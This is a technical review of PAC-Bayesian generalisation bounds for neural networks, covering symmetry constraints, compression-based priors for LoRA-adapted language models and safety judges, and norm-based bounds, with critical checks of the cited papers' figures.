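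Lyle and colleagues compared three neural networks that classify household objects. The input was a list of points on the object's surface, and the order of the points didn't affect the class. PointNet gives the same output whatever the order. A partly invariant network divided the list into eight blocks, and its output was guaranteed to stay the same only if points were reordered within their own block.

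| Network | Training error | Test error | KL, in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.002 | 0.65 | 24,957 | 1.75 |
| Partly invariant | 0.172 | 0.248 | 1,992 | 0.67 |
| PointNet | 0.24 | 0.245 | 944 | 0.533 |

The invariant network has by far the highest training error and the lowest bound. But the three networks have different numbers of weights, and PointNet takes a maximum over the points instead of averaging over orderings, so it is not a direct application of feature averaging, as Lyle and colleagues acknowledge. The table shows that a symmetric design can get a tighter bound, but not how much of the difference is due to symmetry and how much to size.

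### Groups without a uniform distribution

Shifts and changes of scale don't form a compact group, so a total weight of one can't be spread evenly over all of them. The distribution of real images is rarely invariant either. Beck and Ochs give the example of a filled cup of water, which seldom appears upside down.

They deal with both problems by averaging over the transformations as they occur in the data. For an invariant prediction, their map is

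T f(x) = average of f(X) over new inputs X that lie on the orbit of x

If most cups in the data stand upright, f's answers for upright cups dominate the average, which then becomes the answer for the cup at every angle. When the group is compact and the data are invariant, the formula reduces to the uniform average. The map depends on the distribution of the inputs. A prior is allowed to depend on this distribution, but a designer can't compute the map exactly because the distribution is unknown.

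The data-processing inequality needs no assumption about labels, so the complexity term falls or stays the same whether or not the task has the symmetry. Beck and Ochs warn that the complexity term only controls the gap between risk and training error, both of which may stay high or rise under the constraint.

The results about the risk itself rely on three further assumptions. The label must be an equivariant function of the input and independent noise. The action must be *free*, meaning that no transformation except the identity leaves any input unchanged, which rules out a perfectly round image under rotation. The loss must be convex in the prediction and unchanged when the group transforms prediction and label together. Under these assumptions, averaging never raises the risk. The proof moves all inputs on an orbit to one standard position, where they share a label for a given value of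 the noise, and then applies Jensen's inequality to the different predictions. It also follows that an equivariant model has the same distribution of losses on the standard positions as on the original data, so augmentation adds nothing.

Beck and Ochs describe the resulting bound as tighter than McAllester's, but their theorem doesn't establish this for every sample, because it includes no comparable result for training error. A network that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them, but its averaged version may, because the average includes the network's predictions at angles it wasn't trained on.

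### What the experiments compare

Beck and Ochs trained pairs of models, one ordinary and one equivariant, on eight tasks. For the neural networks, they centred a Gaussian prior on weights from a short training run on separate data, then minimised McAllester's bound with a smooth loss and evaluated it with the 0–1 loss. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ModelNet contains three-dimensional shapes. Top Tagging involves identifying whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. Its symmetries are the Lorentz transformations, which convert between the coordinates of moving observers in special relativity. The reductions are relative to the ordinary model.

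| Task and transformations | Reduction in KL | Symmetric model's bound | Reduction in bound | Symmetric model's test error | Reduction in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy regression, scaling | 14.5% | 0.463 | 30.6% | 0.383 | 34.8% |
| MNIST, rotation | 23.3% | 0.505 | 10.5% | 0.219 | 5.3% |
| MNIST, rotation and shift | 18.3% | 0.537 | 10.6% | 0.248 | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 37.7% | 0.958 | 10.4% | 0.723 | 5.0% |
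| CIFAR-100, rotation and shift | 26.4% | 1.332 | 22.6% | 0.945 | 1.5% |
| ModelNet, rotation | 89.2% | 0.938 | 10.9% | 0.868 | 2.0% |
| ModelNet, scaling | 12.5% | 0.525 | 34.2% | 0.424 | 41.5% |
| Top Tagging, Lorentz | 49.8% | 0.591 | 12.5% | 0.419 | 3.8% |

The symmetric model does better in all eight comparisons, but several of the bounds guarantee very little. The CIFAR-100 bound exceeds 1, so it is vacuous. The CIFAR-10 bound certifies an error of at most 0.958, which is higher than the 0.9 error of random guessing.

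Beck and Ochs attribute the tighter bounds mainly to the lower KL divergence. But the bound fell most in the two tasks where the KL divergence fell least and the test error fell most. For scaled ModelNet shapes, judging by the percentages, the error fell by about 30 percentage points and the bound by about 27, so better predictions explain the whole improvement. The KL term accounts for most of the improvement in other tasks, such as rotated MNIST and Top Tagging.

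Some of the figures are inconsistent. For CIFAR-10, the text reports a KL reduction of more than 58 per cent, but the table gives 37.7 per cent. For CIFAR-100, the gap between the bound and the test error roughly halves, but a KL reduction of 26.4 per cent can shrink the square-root term in the bound by only 14 per cent. The CIFAR-100 row would make sense if the KL had fallen *to* 26.4 per cent of its original value.

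A more serious problem is that Beck and Ochs evaluate McAllester's bound on the test set. A test set not used in training supports the ordinary held-out bound, which has no KL term. With MNIST's 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, that would give an error bound of 0.23 for the rotated digits instead of 0.505. The reported gap of 0.286 also matches McAllester's formula only for about 48,000 examples, which suggests that they combined the test error with the size of the training set. If so, the table is useful for comparing models, but the theorem does not guarantee its bounds.

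The neural-network experiments don't test the data-processing inequality either. The ordinary and equivariant networks are different architectures with similar layers, trained separately, as the appendix explains for MNIST. Neither posterior is a projection of the other, so the inequality doesn't predict which should have the lower divergence. The equivariant MNIST network is exactly equivariant only for rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. The theorem about risk also doesn't cover these comparisons, because it requires a convex loss and the reported errors use the 0–1 loss.

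Only the toy example uses an actual projection, which removes two of the five terms in a regression formula. The paper's table lists the example's group as rotations, but the appendix describes changes of scale. Averaging over scale factors would remove those two terms only if the group included negative factors. The loss is squared error on labels that range from about −2 to 4, so it can exceed 1, and McAllester's bound, which assumes a loss between 0 and 1, doesn't apply to it in that form.

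### How large should the group be?

Rotation-invariant networks must often be limited to a finite set of rotations, such as multiples of 90 or 45 degrees. Behboodi and Cesa (2022), in *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*, derive a bound that depends on which set is chosen. It applies to a single trained network and uses the margin argument of Neyshabur and colleagues, with Gaussian noise added to the weights.

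The derivation splits each layer's features into the smallest blocks on which the group acts separately. For rotations of the plane, each block corresponds to a frequency, the number of times the feature repeats in one full turn. An equivariant layer can connect only blocks of the same type, and the weights inside each connection follow a fixed pattern. With the total number of features held constant, a layer built on a group of |H| transformations therefore has only 1/|H| as many free weights as an unconstrained layer. The noise added to the weights must be small enough to preserve the margin, and the shared pattern allows more noise in each free weight. The bound is lower when a layer uses many different blocks than when it repeats one block many times.

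In experiments on rotated and reflected MNIST digits, larger symmetry groups gave a smaller gap between training and test error at every training-set size. On synthetic data with only low frequencies, enlarging the group beyond a few rotations did little to reduce the gap, but with high frequencies the gap kept shrinking as the group grew. The bound followed both patterns, whereas applying the earlier argument directly to the same networks did not capture the effect of the group.

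However, the new bound is a weaker guarantee than the earlier one. It is numerically larger, and Behboodi and Cesa report that it doesn't decrease as expected when the training set grows. A designer can use it to choose between groups for a given data set, but not to certify how well the resulting model will generalise.

### What a wrong symmetry costs

Suppose every handwritten 9 were an upside-down 6, and each digit made up a tenth of the images. A classifier invariant under all rotations must give both digits the same label, so it errs on at least 10 per cent of images. Restricting the data to small tilts doesn't help, because an upright 6 is still a rotation of an upright 9.

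The earlier classifier had 2 per cent training error on 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500 nats and a binary-kl bound of 0.0995. If a correct symmetry halves the divergence without changing the training error, the bound falls to 0.069. If the symmetry makes 6 and 9 indistinguishable, the bound is at least 0.113, even with a divergence of zero.

You can't tell from the size of a class which case applies. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18. Three examples map the inputs 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. One class contains all 361 straight lines, and another contains 361 cubics that share the same two leading terms. Each class includes a rule that fits all three examples, so a bound based on class size is the same for both, but for the input 0 the line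 predicts 0 and the cubic predicts 9.

*Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) studies symmetries that hold only partly. It treats the gap between risk and training error separately from the *approximation error*, the lowest risk that any model in the class can reach. It bounds the gap using covering numbers and Rademacher complexity instead of a prior. Like the data-processing inequality, this bound holds whether or not the data have the symmetry. A mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's can raise the approximation error. For squared error and noise-free labels, the approximation error of a fully invariant class is the variance of the label within an orbit, averaged over orbits, which is zero if the label is constant on every orbit.

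Their combined result has two settings. Let s be the share of the group's transformations that the model must respect, and let ε be how far its loss may change under them. For a finite group and enough data, the sum of the gap and the approximation error is at most of order

2ε + ( max(0, C·s^(1/d) − ε) )² + C₁/√(ns)

plus a term that depends on neither setting. Here d is the dimension of the group, and C and C₁ are constants. More symmetry shrinks the last term, as if the sample were larger, but raises the middle one. With ε = 0, some intermediate share s can therefore be best.

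Petrache and Trivedi read this as confirmation that a model's symmetry should match that of the data, but the formula supports a weaker claim, because C depends on how quickly the label can change between nearby inputs, not on whether the label is symmetric. If the labels are perfectly invariant, full symmetry has no approximation error, but the formula still adds C². The s that minimises this upper bound may therefore be far from the best choice for a given task.

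The formula plausibly describes how the trade-off changes with the amount of data. With d = 1 and Petrache and Trivedi's illustrative constants, the best share of the group is about 33 per cent for 10,000 examples and 13 per cent for a million. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that convolutional networks, which have shift symmetry built in, have largely been replaced by models with weaker built-in structure. If a symmetry holds only approximately, imposing it causes an approximation error that stays the same as the sample grows, while the resulting reduction in estimation error shrinks towards zero.

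## Do compressed and low-dimensional models get tighter bounds?

A designer can limit the number of bits in a model without knowing whether the task has a symmetry. A shorter description always lowers the complexity term, but it tightens the bound only if some short model also fits the data. For language models, researchers have found short models that fit by keeping a trained network fixed and compressing only a small change to it.

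### How a code becomes a prior

A code assigns each hypothesis h a string of ℓ(h) bits. Suppose that no string is the beginning of another, so that a decoder can tell where each one ends. By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−ℓ(h)) then sum to at most one, so they can serve as a prior. For a posterior that puts all its weight on h,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ℓ(h)·log 2

Each bit therefore costs at most 0.69 nats.

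A compressed file doesn't mark its own end, so the code has to begin with the file's length. One efficient way to encode that length, the Elias δ code, adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file and 28 bits to a million-bit file. Many papers call the resulting prior a Solomonoff prior. Strictly, a Solomonoff prior uses the length of the shortest program that outputs h. That length can't be computed, but any actual code gives an upper limit on it.

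The designer must fix the code and the decoder before seeing the data. The decoder may contain anything fixed in advance, including a network with billions of trained weights, without adding to ℓ(h).

Fewer than 2^k strings have fewer than k bits, so a code that shortens the descriptions of some hypotheses must leave others with long ones. The theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues implies that such a code tightens the bound only if it assigns the short strings to hypotheses with low training error.

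### Shortening a neural network

A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, or about 78 billion nats. The square-root bound can be below 1 only if KL(Q‖P) is less than 2n, so this network would need at least 39 billion examples.

*Quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Even at one bit per weight, describing the network would take 4.9 billion nats, so the description also has to contain fewer numbers.

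In *random subspace* training, the weights are w = w₀ + Gz, where w₀ is a fixed starting point and G is a fixed random matrix. The learner adjusts only the short vector z. A decoder can regenerate G from the seed of a random number generator, so a description of the trained model needs only z and the seed.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so W = W₀ + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072 at rank r = 16 and 8,192 at r = 1.

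In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for classifiers trained on ImageNet. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds for image classifiers by combining random subspaces with quantisation. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended the approach to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They pretrained it with SubLoRA, which trains the LoRA matrices inside a random subspace. Quantising and coding a conventionally trained network gave only vacuous bounds, so they had to restrict the parameters during training as well.

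### Safety judges

A safety judge is a language model that labels text, such as a user's prompt and another model's response, as safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted five existing judges to four benchmarks. They used all the training examples both to fit each adapter and to compute its certificate. The judges were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

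They compared five ways of storing the change to the judge:

| Adapter | Numbers the learner can change | Quantisation scales |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | r rows and r columns for each weight matrix | one per stored matrix |
| LoRA-XS | r² for each weight matrix | one per stored matrix |
| LoRA-TN | u for each weight matrix | one per stored vector |
| LoRA-TT | u for each layer | one per layer |
| LoRA-GT | u for each layer | one for the whole model |

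LoRA-XS approximates the frozen matrix by its strongest directions, W₀ ≈ UΣVᵀ, and the learner changes only the small matrix R in W = W₀ + UΣRVᵀ. The last three adapters are versions of TinyLoRA, which also restricts R to a weighted sum of u fixed random matrices, so the learner chooses only the u weights. LoRA-TT shares these weights among all the matrices in a layer.

Lamb and colleagues introduce LoRA-GT, which changes only the quantisation. With two bits, each stored weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder multiplies it by a *scale*, a 16-bit number that restores its size. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers. With u = 1, LoRA-TT needs 576 bits, 64 for the weights and 512 for the scales. LoRA-GT needs only 80 bits because it uses a single scale for all layers. For a given scale, the learner chooses among 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible changes to the judge.

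The smallest benchmark has 792 training examples. The length prefix increases 576 bits to 592 (410 nats) and 80 bits to 91 (63 nats). For δ = 0.05, going from 410 nats to 63 lowers the complexity term in the square-root bound from 0.51 to 0.21. If the judge errs on 15 per cent of the training examples, the binary-kl bound falls from 0.65, which is above the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip, to 0.34.

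These figures are illustrative, because the actual descriptions also include the random seed and are losslessly compressed if that shortens them. Lamb and colleagues use at most five extra bits to record which settings they selected. Their certificate is equivalent to the inverted binary kl.

### Better certificates, worse judges

Lamb and colleagues certified the 0–1 loss and the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the correct label. With five judges and four benchmarks, this gives 40 comparisons. LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate in all 40, and they report that the bounds for standard LoRA were all vacuous. The table gives the range over the five judges for the 0–1 loss after quantisation.

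| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA, test error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-XS, certificate | LoRA-GT, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

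Even 300,567 examples are too few to give a useful bound for standard LoRA on BeaverTails, where its adapters take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe. Lamb and colleagues list a certificate of 1.000 for all of them, although the binary kl bound is slightly lower for the smallest. A rank-1 adapter for the smaller Llama Guard takes 810,384 bits and has a training error of about 15 per cent, which gives a bound of roughly 0.93, still much worse than guessing.

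Moving from LoRA to LoRA-GT on BeaverTails lowers the certificate from 1.000 to between 0.169 and 0.226 but raises the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Most of this increase is present before quantisation, so it comes from having so few trainable parameters.

Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, but their tables contain large exceptions. On Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard errs on 11.8 per cent of test examples with LoRA, 18.5 per cent with LoRA-XS and 28.2 per cent with LoRA-GT. LoRA-GT nevertheless has a lower certificate than LoRA-XS (0.322 against 0.382), so someone who chose between the two by certificate would deploy the judge that makes about 50 per cent more errors.

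Standard LoRA has the lowest test risk and the highest certificate in all 40 comparisons. Lamb and colleagues selected its settings by test risk, which favours it slightly, but the results still give no evidence that compression makes a judge generalise better. They also find that the order of description lengths matches the order of certificates in 39 of the 40 cases. A close match is expected, because the formula for the certificate includes the description length.

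The certificates depend heavily on the quality of the original judge. Its billions of weights add nothing to the description because the developers fixed them before anyone drew the sample, so an unadapted judge needs no description. On Egida, an unadapted judge with a training error of about 32 per cent would get the same certificate, 0.367, as the smallest Qwen3Guard gets after adaptation with LoRA-GT. Adapting a judge therefore improves its certificate only if the training error falls by more than the added complexity term.

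### Comparison with a held-out test set

A bound computed on held-out data has no KL term, so a long description of the model does not loosen it. Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayesian certificates with such bounds while varying the share of training data they held out. When they held out very little, the certificate was lower by as much as 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter when they held out about 10 per cent of the data on these two benchmarks and 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other.

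A held-out set also lets the designer use a more accurate adapter. If standard LoRA still errs on about 9 per cent of Egida examples when trained on a tenth less data, the 79 held-out examples would give an upper bound of about 19 per cent on its error rate, roughly half the best PAC-Bayesian bound on that benchmark.

Lamb and colleagues object that held-out bounds give no information about which properties help a model generalise, because two adapters with the same held-out error get the same bound even if one is a thousand times longer. This is a reason to study compression bounds, but a user who only wants a guarantee for one judge would usually do better to hold out some data.

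### When shorter descriptions stop helping

Quantisation shortens the description and usually raises the training error. Lamb and colleagues call this change in error *distortion*. They prove a simple sufficient condition for quantisation to tighten the certificate, or at least leave it no worse:

λ·(increase in training error) ≤ reduction in KL(Q‖P), in nats

Here λ is the value that minimises the bound before quantisation. It grows roughly as √(n·KL), so with a larger sample, a given saving in nats offsets a smaller increase in error.

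In the earlier example, with one number for each of 32 layers, using four bits per number and one shared scale gives a description of 144 bits and a complexity of 110 nats. Using two bits per number reduces these to 80 bits and 63 nats. With 792 examples, this lowers the square-root complexity term from 0.271 to 0.210, so the bound improves if the training error rises by less than 6.1 percentage points. With 300,567 examples, the term falls only from 0.0141 to 0.0110, so the bound gets worse if the training error rises by more than 0.3 points.

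The measured distortion lies between these limits. Averaged over 60 LoRA-GT adapters, two-bit quantisation raised the training risk by 6.5 points and four-bit quantisation by 0.4. On average, two bits gave lower certificates on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, while four bits gave lower certificates on Aegis and BeaverTails. Some models differed from these averages. For example, the largest Qwen3Guard had its best BeaverTails certificate with two bits.

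The choice of scale affects distortion but not the number of bits in the raw description. With two bits, the obvious scale is the smallest one that lets the largest weight round to 1 without exceeding the permitted range, but it turns every weight smaller than a third of the largest into zero. Lamb and colleagues searched for a smaller scale, which clips a few large weights but preserves more of the small ones. This reduced the average two-bit distortion from 12.5 points to 6.5.

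The model with the tightest bound may not have the lowest test error. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, choosing the LoRA-GT settings that gave the tightest bound led to a bound of 0.394 and a test error of 20.4 per cent, while choosing them by error on a held-out tenth of the data led to a bound of 0.568 and a test error of 16.8 per cent. The test set has only 196 examples, so the two models' error counts differ by about seven.

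### Searching with a large model and certifying a small one

The bound depends on the final model's description, not on how the learner found it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this to certify models that solve mathematical problems, write programs, answer general-knowledge questions and translate questions into database queries. During training, the model generates answers, a program checks them, and the learner makes correct answers more likely.

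They first train a "teacher" with rank-64 LoRA. They then train a "student", which starts from the same base model but uses TinyLoRA, to imitate the teacher on text the student generates. Finally, they quantise the student's adapter to five levels. The student keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, and its compressed adapter is on average about 1/14,800 the size of the teacher's.

Language models choose words at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Zhu and colleagues handle this by drawing all the random numbers separately from the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the adapter, and the usual argument with unequal weights applies. For m prompts and k generated answers per prompt, their bound subtracts from the training accuracy

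(1 + 1/√k)·√( (C·log 2 + 2·log C + log(2/δ)) / (2m) )

where C is the compressed size in bits. Generating more answers reduces only the first factor. With k = 64 it is already down to 1.125, so a much tighter bound would need more prompts or a shorter adapter.

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and the data sets had between 438,908 and 2,544,390 prompts. The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. Training TinyLoRA without a teacher lowered the certified accuracy by 15 per cent on average. The restriction therefore worked better when Zhu and colleagues imposed it after searching for a good model.

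Their experiments with standard LoRA agree with those of Lamb and colleagues. Even at rank 1, LoRA gave vacuous bounds on the 4-billion-parameter model at every quantisation level. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the certified accuracy was only slightly above random guessing and lower than the model's accuracy before training.

### Can ordinary LoRA have a non-vacuous bound?

Low rank also reduces classical measures of complexity. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios et al., 2025) studies adapters in which one of the two LoRA matrices is random and frozen. It proves a bound on the gap between risk and training error that shrinks like 1/√n, and shows that no bound can shrink faster in general. The main term has a constant factor of 24, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the gap scales than for certifying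 a particular model.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for rank-16 LoRA on the Llama-2 language models. This appears to conflict with the results for standard LoRA above. The training set was Alpaca, which has about 52,000 instructions with answers. Guo divides the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so uniform guessing has a loss of 1.

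| Llama-2 model | Training loss | Bound with documents as examples | Bound with tokens as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.847 | 1.148 | 0.918 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.791 | 1.117 | 0.873 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.724 | 1.071 | 0.822 |

When each document counts as one example, all three bounds are vacuous, which agrees with the other studies. They fall below 1 only when Guo replaces the number of documents with the much larger number of tokens. The theorem for independent examples doesn't justify this step because tokens in the same document depend on one another, so a token-level bound needs a separate argument for dependent data.

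A second problem is that the prior depends on the training data, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Guo's proof uses a Gaussian prior centred at zero and sets its variance to the average squared weight of the trained adapter. A union bound over a list of variances, like the one for λ, would fix this and loosen the bound only slightly.

The repaired bound would still be far too large. This choice of variance makes the term ‖m‖²/(2σ²) in the KL divergence between Gaussians equal to half the number of adapter weights. The adapter for the smallest Llama-2 has 8.4 million weights, so the divergence is at least 4.2 million nats, or about 6 million bits. That figure is within the range that Lamb and colleagues measured for standard LoRA.

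With 52,000 documents, a divergence of 4.2 million nats gives a square-root complexity term above 6. The reported gap of 0.071 between the token-level bound and the training loss would require more than 400 million independent tokens, or about 8,000 for each Alpaca example, but Llama-2's context window holds only 4,096. A much wider prior would reduce the term ‖m‖²/(2σ²), but the posterior would then have to be almost as wide to keep the rest of the divergence small, and its random noise would overwhelm the learned weights.

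Other figures in the thesis are also inconsistent. In a worked example with rank r = 16 and N = 2,000 documents, Guo gives √(r(d+k)/N) as about 0.18, where d + k = 8,192 is the sum of a weight matrix's two dimensions. The correct value is about 8, and including all 64 adapted matrices, as the theorem requires, raises it to 65. If the labels in the table are right, the smallest model's training loss is about 9.1 nats per token, close to the 10.8 that Guo gives for uniform guessing. The reported bounds therefore can't be valid certificates for standard LoRA.

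## Do limits on norms, smoothness or physical law tighten the bound?

Limiting the size of a network's weights doesn't reduce their number, but it can keep the posterior close to the prior. Gaussian distributions make the effect easy to calculate. Let the prior be N(0, σ²I), which gives every weight independent noise of standard deviation σ around zero. Let the posterior be N(w, σ²I), with the same noise around the learned weights w. The earlier formula for the divergence between two Gaussians then reduces to

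KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A constraint can lower this number by keeping w near the prior's centre. It can also make the network less sensitive to noise in its weights, so that the designer can use a larger σ without raising the training error R̂(Q).

### Shorter weights or more noise

Suppose a linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of the score w·x, where every input has length 1, ‖w‖² = 10 and σ = 0.1. Suppose also that every training example has a score 0.205 away from zero on the correct side. The noise in each score is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, so the randomised classifier errs on 2 per cent of training predictions. The divergence is 10/0.02 = 500 nats. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, these values match the earlier running example, so the binary-kl bound is again 0.0995.

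Suppose a constraint halves the length of w by removing weights that contribute nothing to the scores. Then ‖w‖² is 2.5, the divergence is 125 nats and the bound is 0.052. Suppose instead that the constraint leads the learner to a different w, which has the original length but doubles every score. The designer can then double σ to 0.2 without changing the 2 per cent error, and the divergence is again 125 nats.

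The two improvements are equal because only the ratio ‖w‖/σ matters for this classifier. Simply halving w does not tighten the bound, because it also halves every score. σ then has to halve too, which returns the divergence to 500 nats. ReLU networks without bias terms behave similarly. Halving all the weights in a five-layer network divides its outputs by 32 and leaves every predicted class the same.

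Limiting only ‖w‖ is a form of confinement, so it can't lower the best available bound. It can still help a learner that doesn't use the bound during training.

### Cutting the prior to a ball

A designer could instead condition the prior on a norm ball, the set of weight vectors no longer than some radius. In high dimensions this barely reduces the KL term unless the ball is too small for the posterior. With 10,000 weights and σ = 0.1, nearly all draws from the prior have a length within a few tenths of 10, and draws from a posterior with ‖w‖² = 10 have a length of about 10.5. A ball of radius 11 holds practically all of both distributions, so conditioning on it reduces the KL term by less than 10⁻⁴⁰ nats, even though it excludes an infinite volume of weight vectors.

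A ball of radius 5 would save nearly 3,200 nats, but the posterior lies almost entirely outside it. Fitting inside would require a posterior standard deviation of about 0.05 or less in each weight. Narrowing the posterior from 0.1 to 0.05 adds about 3,180 nats to its divergence from the original prior, which roughly cancels the saving. The designer could have got the same result by starting with a narrower Gaussian prior.

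### From weight noise to spectral norms

Noise tolerance is harder to calculate for a deep network, because noise in one layer passes through all the later ones. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) bounds the effect of this noise using two norms. The *spectral norm* ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector. The *Frobenius norm* ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W.

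Take a ReLU network with L layers, each at most k units wide, and inputs of length at most B. Add a noise matrix U_i to each weight matrix W_i. If no ‖U_i‖₂ exceeds ‖W_i‖₂/L, the output moves by at most

e·B·(Π ‖W_i‖₂)·Σ ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂

A smoothness constraint enters the bound through the product of spectral norms. This product is also a Lipschitz constant of the network, so it limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

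The rest of the proof chooses σ. Neyshabur and colleagues first rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, which leaves the function unchanged. With probability at least one half, Gaussian noise has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2k·log(4kL)) in every layer. Their σ is small enough that noise of this size moves the output by less than the γ/4 that their margin argument allows. Since σ depends on β, they apply a union bound over a list of values of β, as for λ. If β itself is on the list, the divergence is

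KL(Q‖P) = 882·L²·k·log(4kL)·(B²β^(2L)/γ²)·Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²

and the bound for the network without noise is

R(w) ≤ R̂_γ(w) + 4√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(6n/δ)) / (n−1) )

where R̂_γ(w) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. Forcing the spectral norms down therefore helps only if the margins shrink by less than the product of the norms does.

### How loose are these bounds?

Neyshabur and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which B times the product of spectral norms is about as small as the margin. Suppose the two are equal, the network has three layers of width 100, and each weight matrix has rank one, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. The divergence is still about 17 million nats. With 60,000 examples the complexity term is 67, and bringing it down to 1 would take about 270 million examples. Realistic weight matrices have much larger Frobenius norms relative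 to their spectral norms, which makes the bound worse.

A large constant would matter less if the bound rose and fell with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this on MNIST with five-layer networks of width 1,024. They trained each network on batches of one example until it classified 99 per cent of its training data with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, while the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues and a related one by Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

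This happened because the norms grew with the sample size n. The product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance between the final and initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The prior can be centred on the random initial weights, since these don't depend on the data, but the squared distance in the KL term then grows at least as fast as n^0.8. After division by n, the complexity term hardly falls as n increases, even if the network tolerates the same σ at every n. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) likewise found that both the L₂ norm and the product of spectral norms grew with the sample on MNIST, though the L₂ norm grew far more slowly.

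Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that restricting the hypotheses doesn't always tighten the bound. They constructed problems in which gradient descent learns well, then kept only the classifiers it would output, all with a test error of at most some small ε. A bound on the largest gap between test and training error over this set is still at least 1−ε, because for a typical sample the set contains a classifier that is wrong on nearly all of that sample despite its low test error. They show that PAC-Bayesian bounds are also nearly vacuous for these problems. Their results leave open whether such bounds work when training includes an explicit norm penalty, such as weight decay.

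Later reviews of the field also criticise norm-based bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls most existing ones vacuous, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) says that some are negatively correlated with generalisation, meaning that models with smaller bounds tend to generalise worse.

The bound is loose largely because it uses a worst-case estimate of noise tolerance, which a learner can measure instead. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy searched numerically for a wide Gaussian around the trained weights that kept the average training error low. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are much tighter than theirs.

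### Different noise in different directions

Equal noise in every weight is wasteful, because some directions in weight space hardly affect the output. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the posterior have a different width in each direction. They describe the network by a *sensitivity matrix* J, chosen so that weight noise u moves the output by at most ‖Ju‖. For a given J, they minimise an upper limit on the KL term and obtain the noise covariance σ²C, with

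C = ( I + (c·‖w‖²/γ²)·JᵀJ )⁻¹

where c is about 65. Sensitive directions get less noise, and directions that don't affect the output keep the prior's full width.

The resulting bounds have the same form as before, with a different factor in place of k·log(kL):

| Sensitivity matrix | Factor under the square root | Value for L = 5, k = 1,000 and 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | k·log(kL) | about 8,500 |
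| Equal sensitivity within each layer | k² | 1,000,000 |
| Low rank, one direction per class | number of classes | 10 |

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that equal sensitivity within each layer makes the bound looser for wide networks. The low-rank version is a large improvement in theory. A network with ten outputs can respond to a small change in one layer's weights in at most ten independent ways, so this version protects only ten directions per layer.

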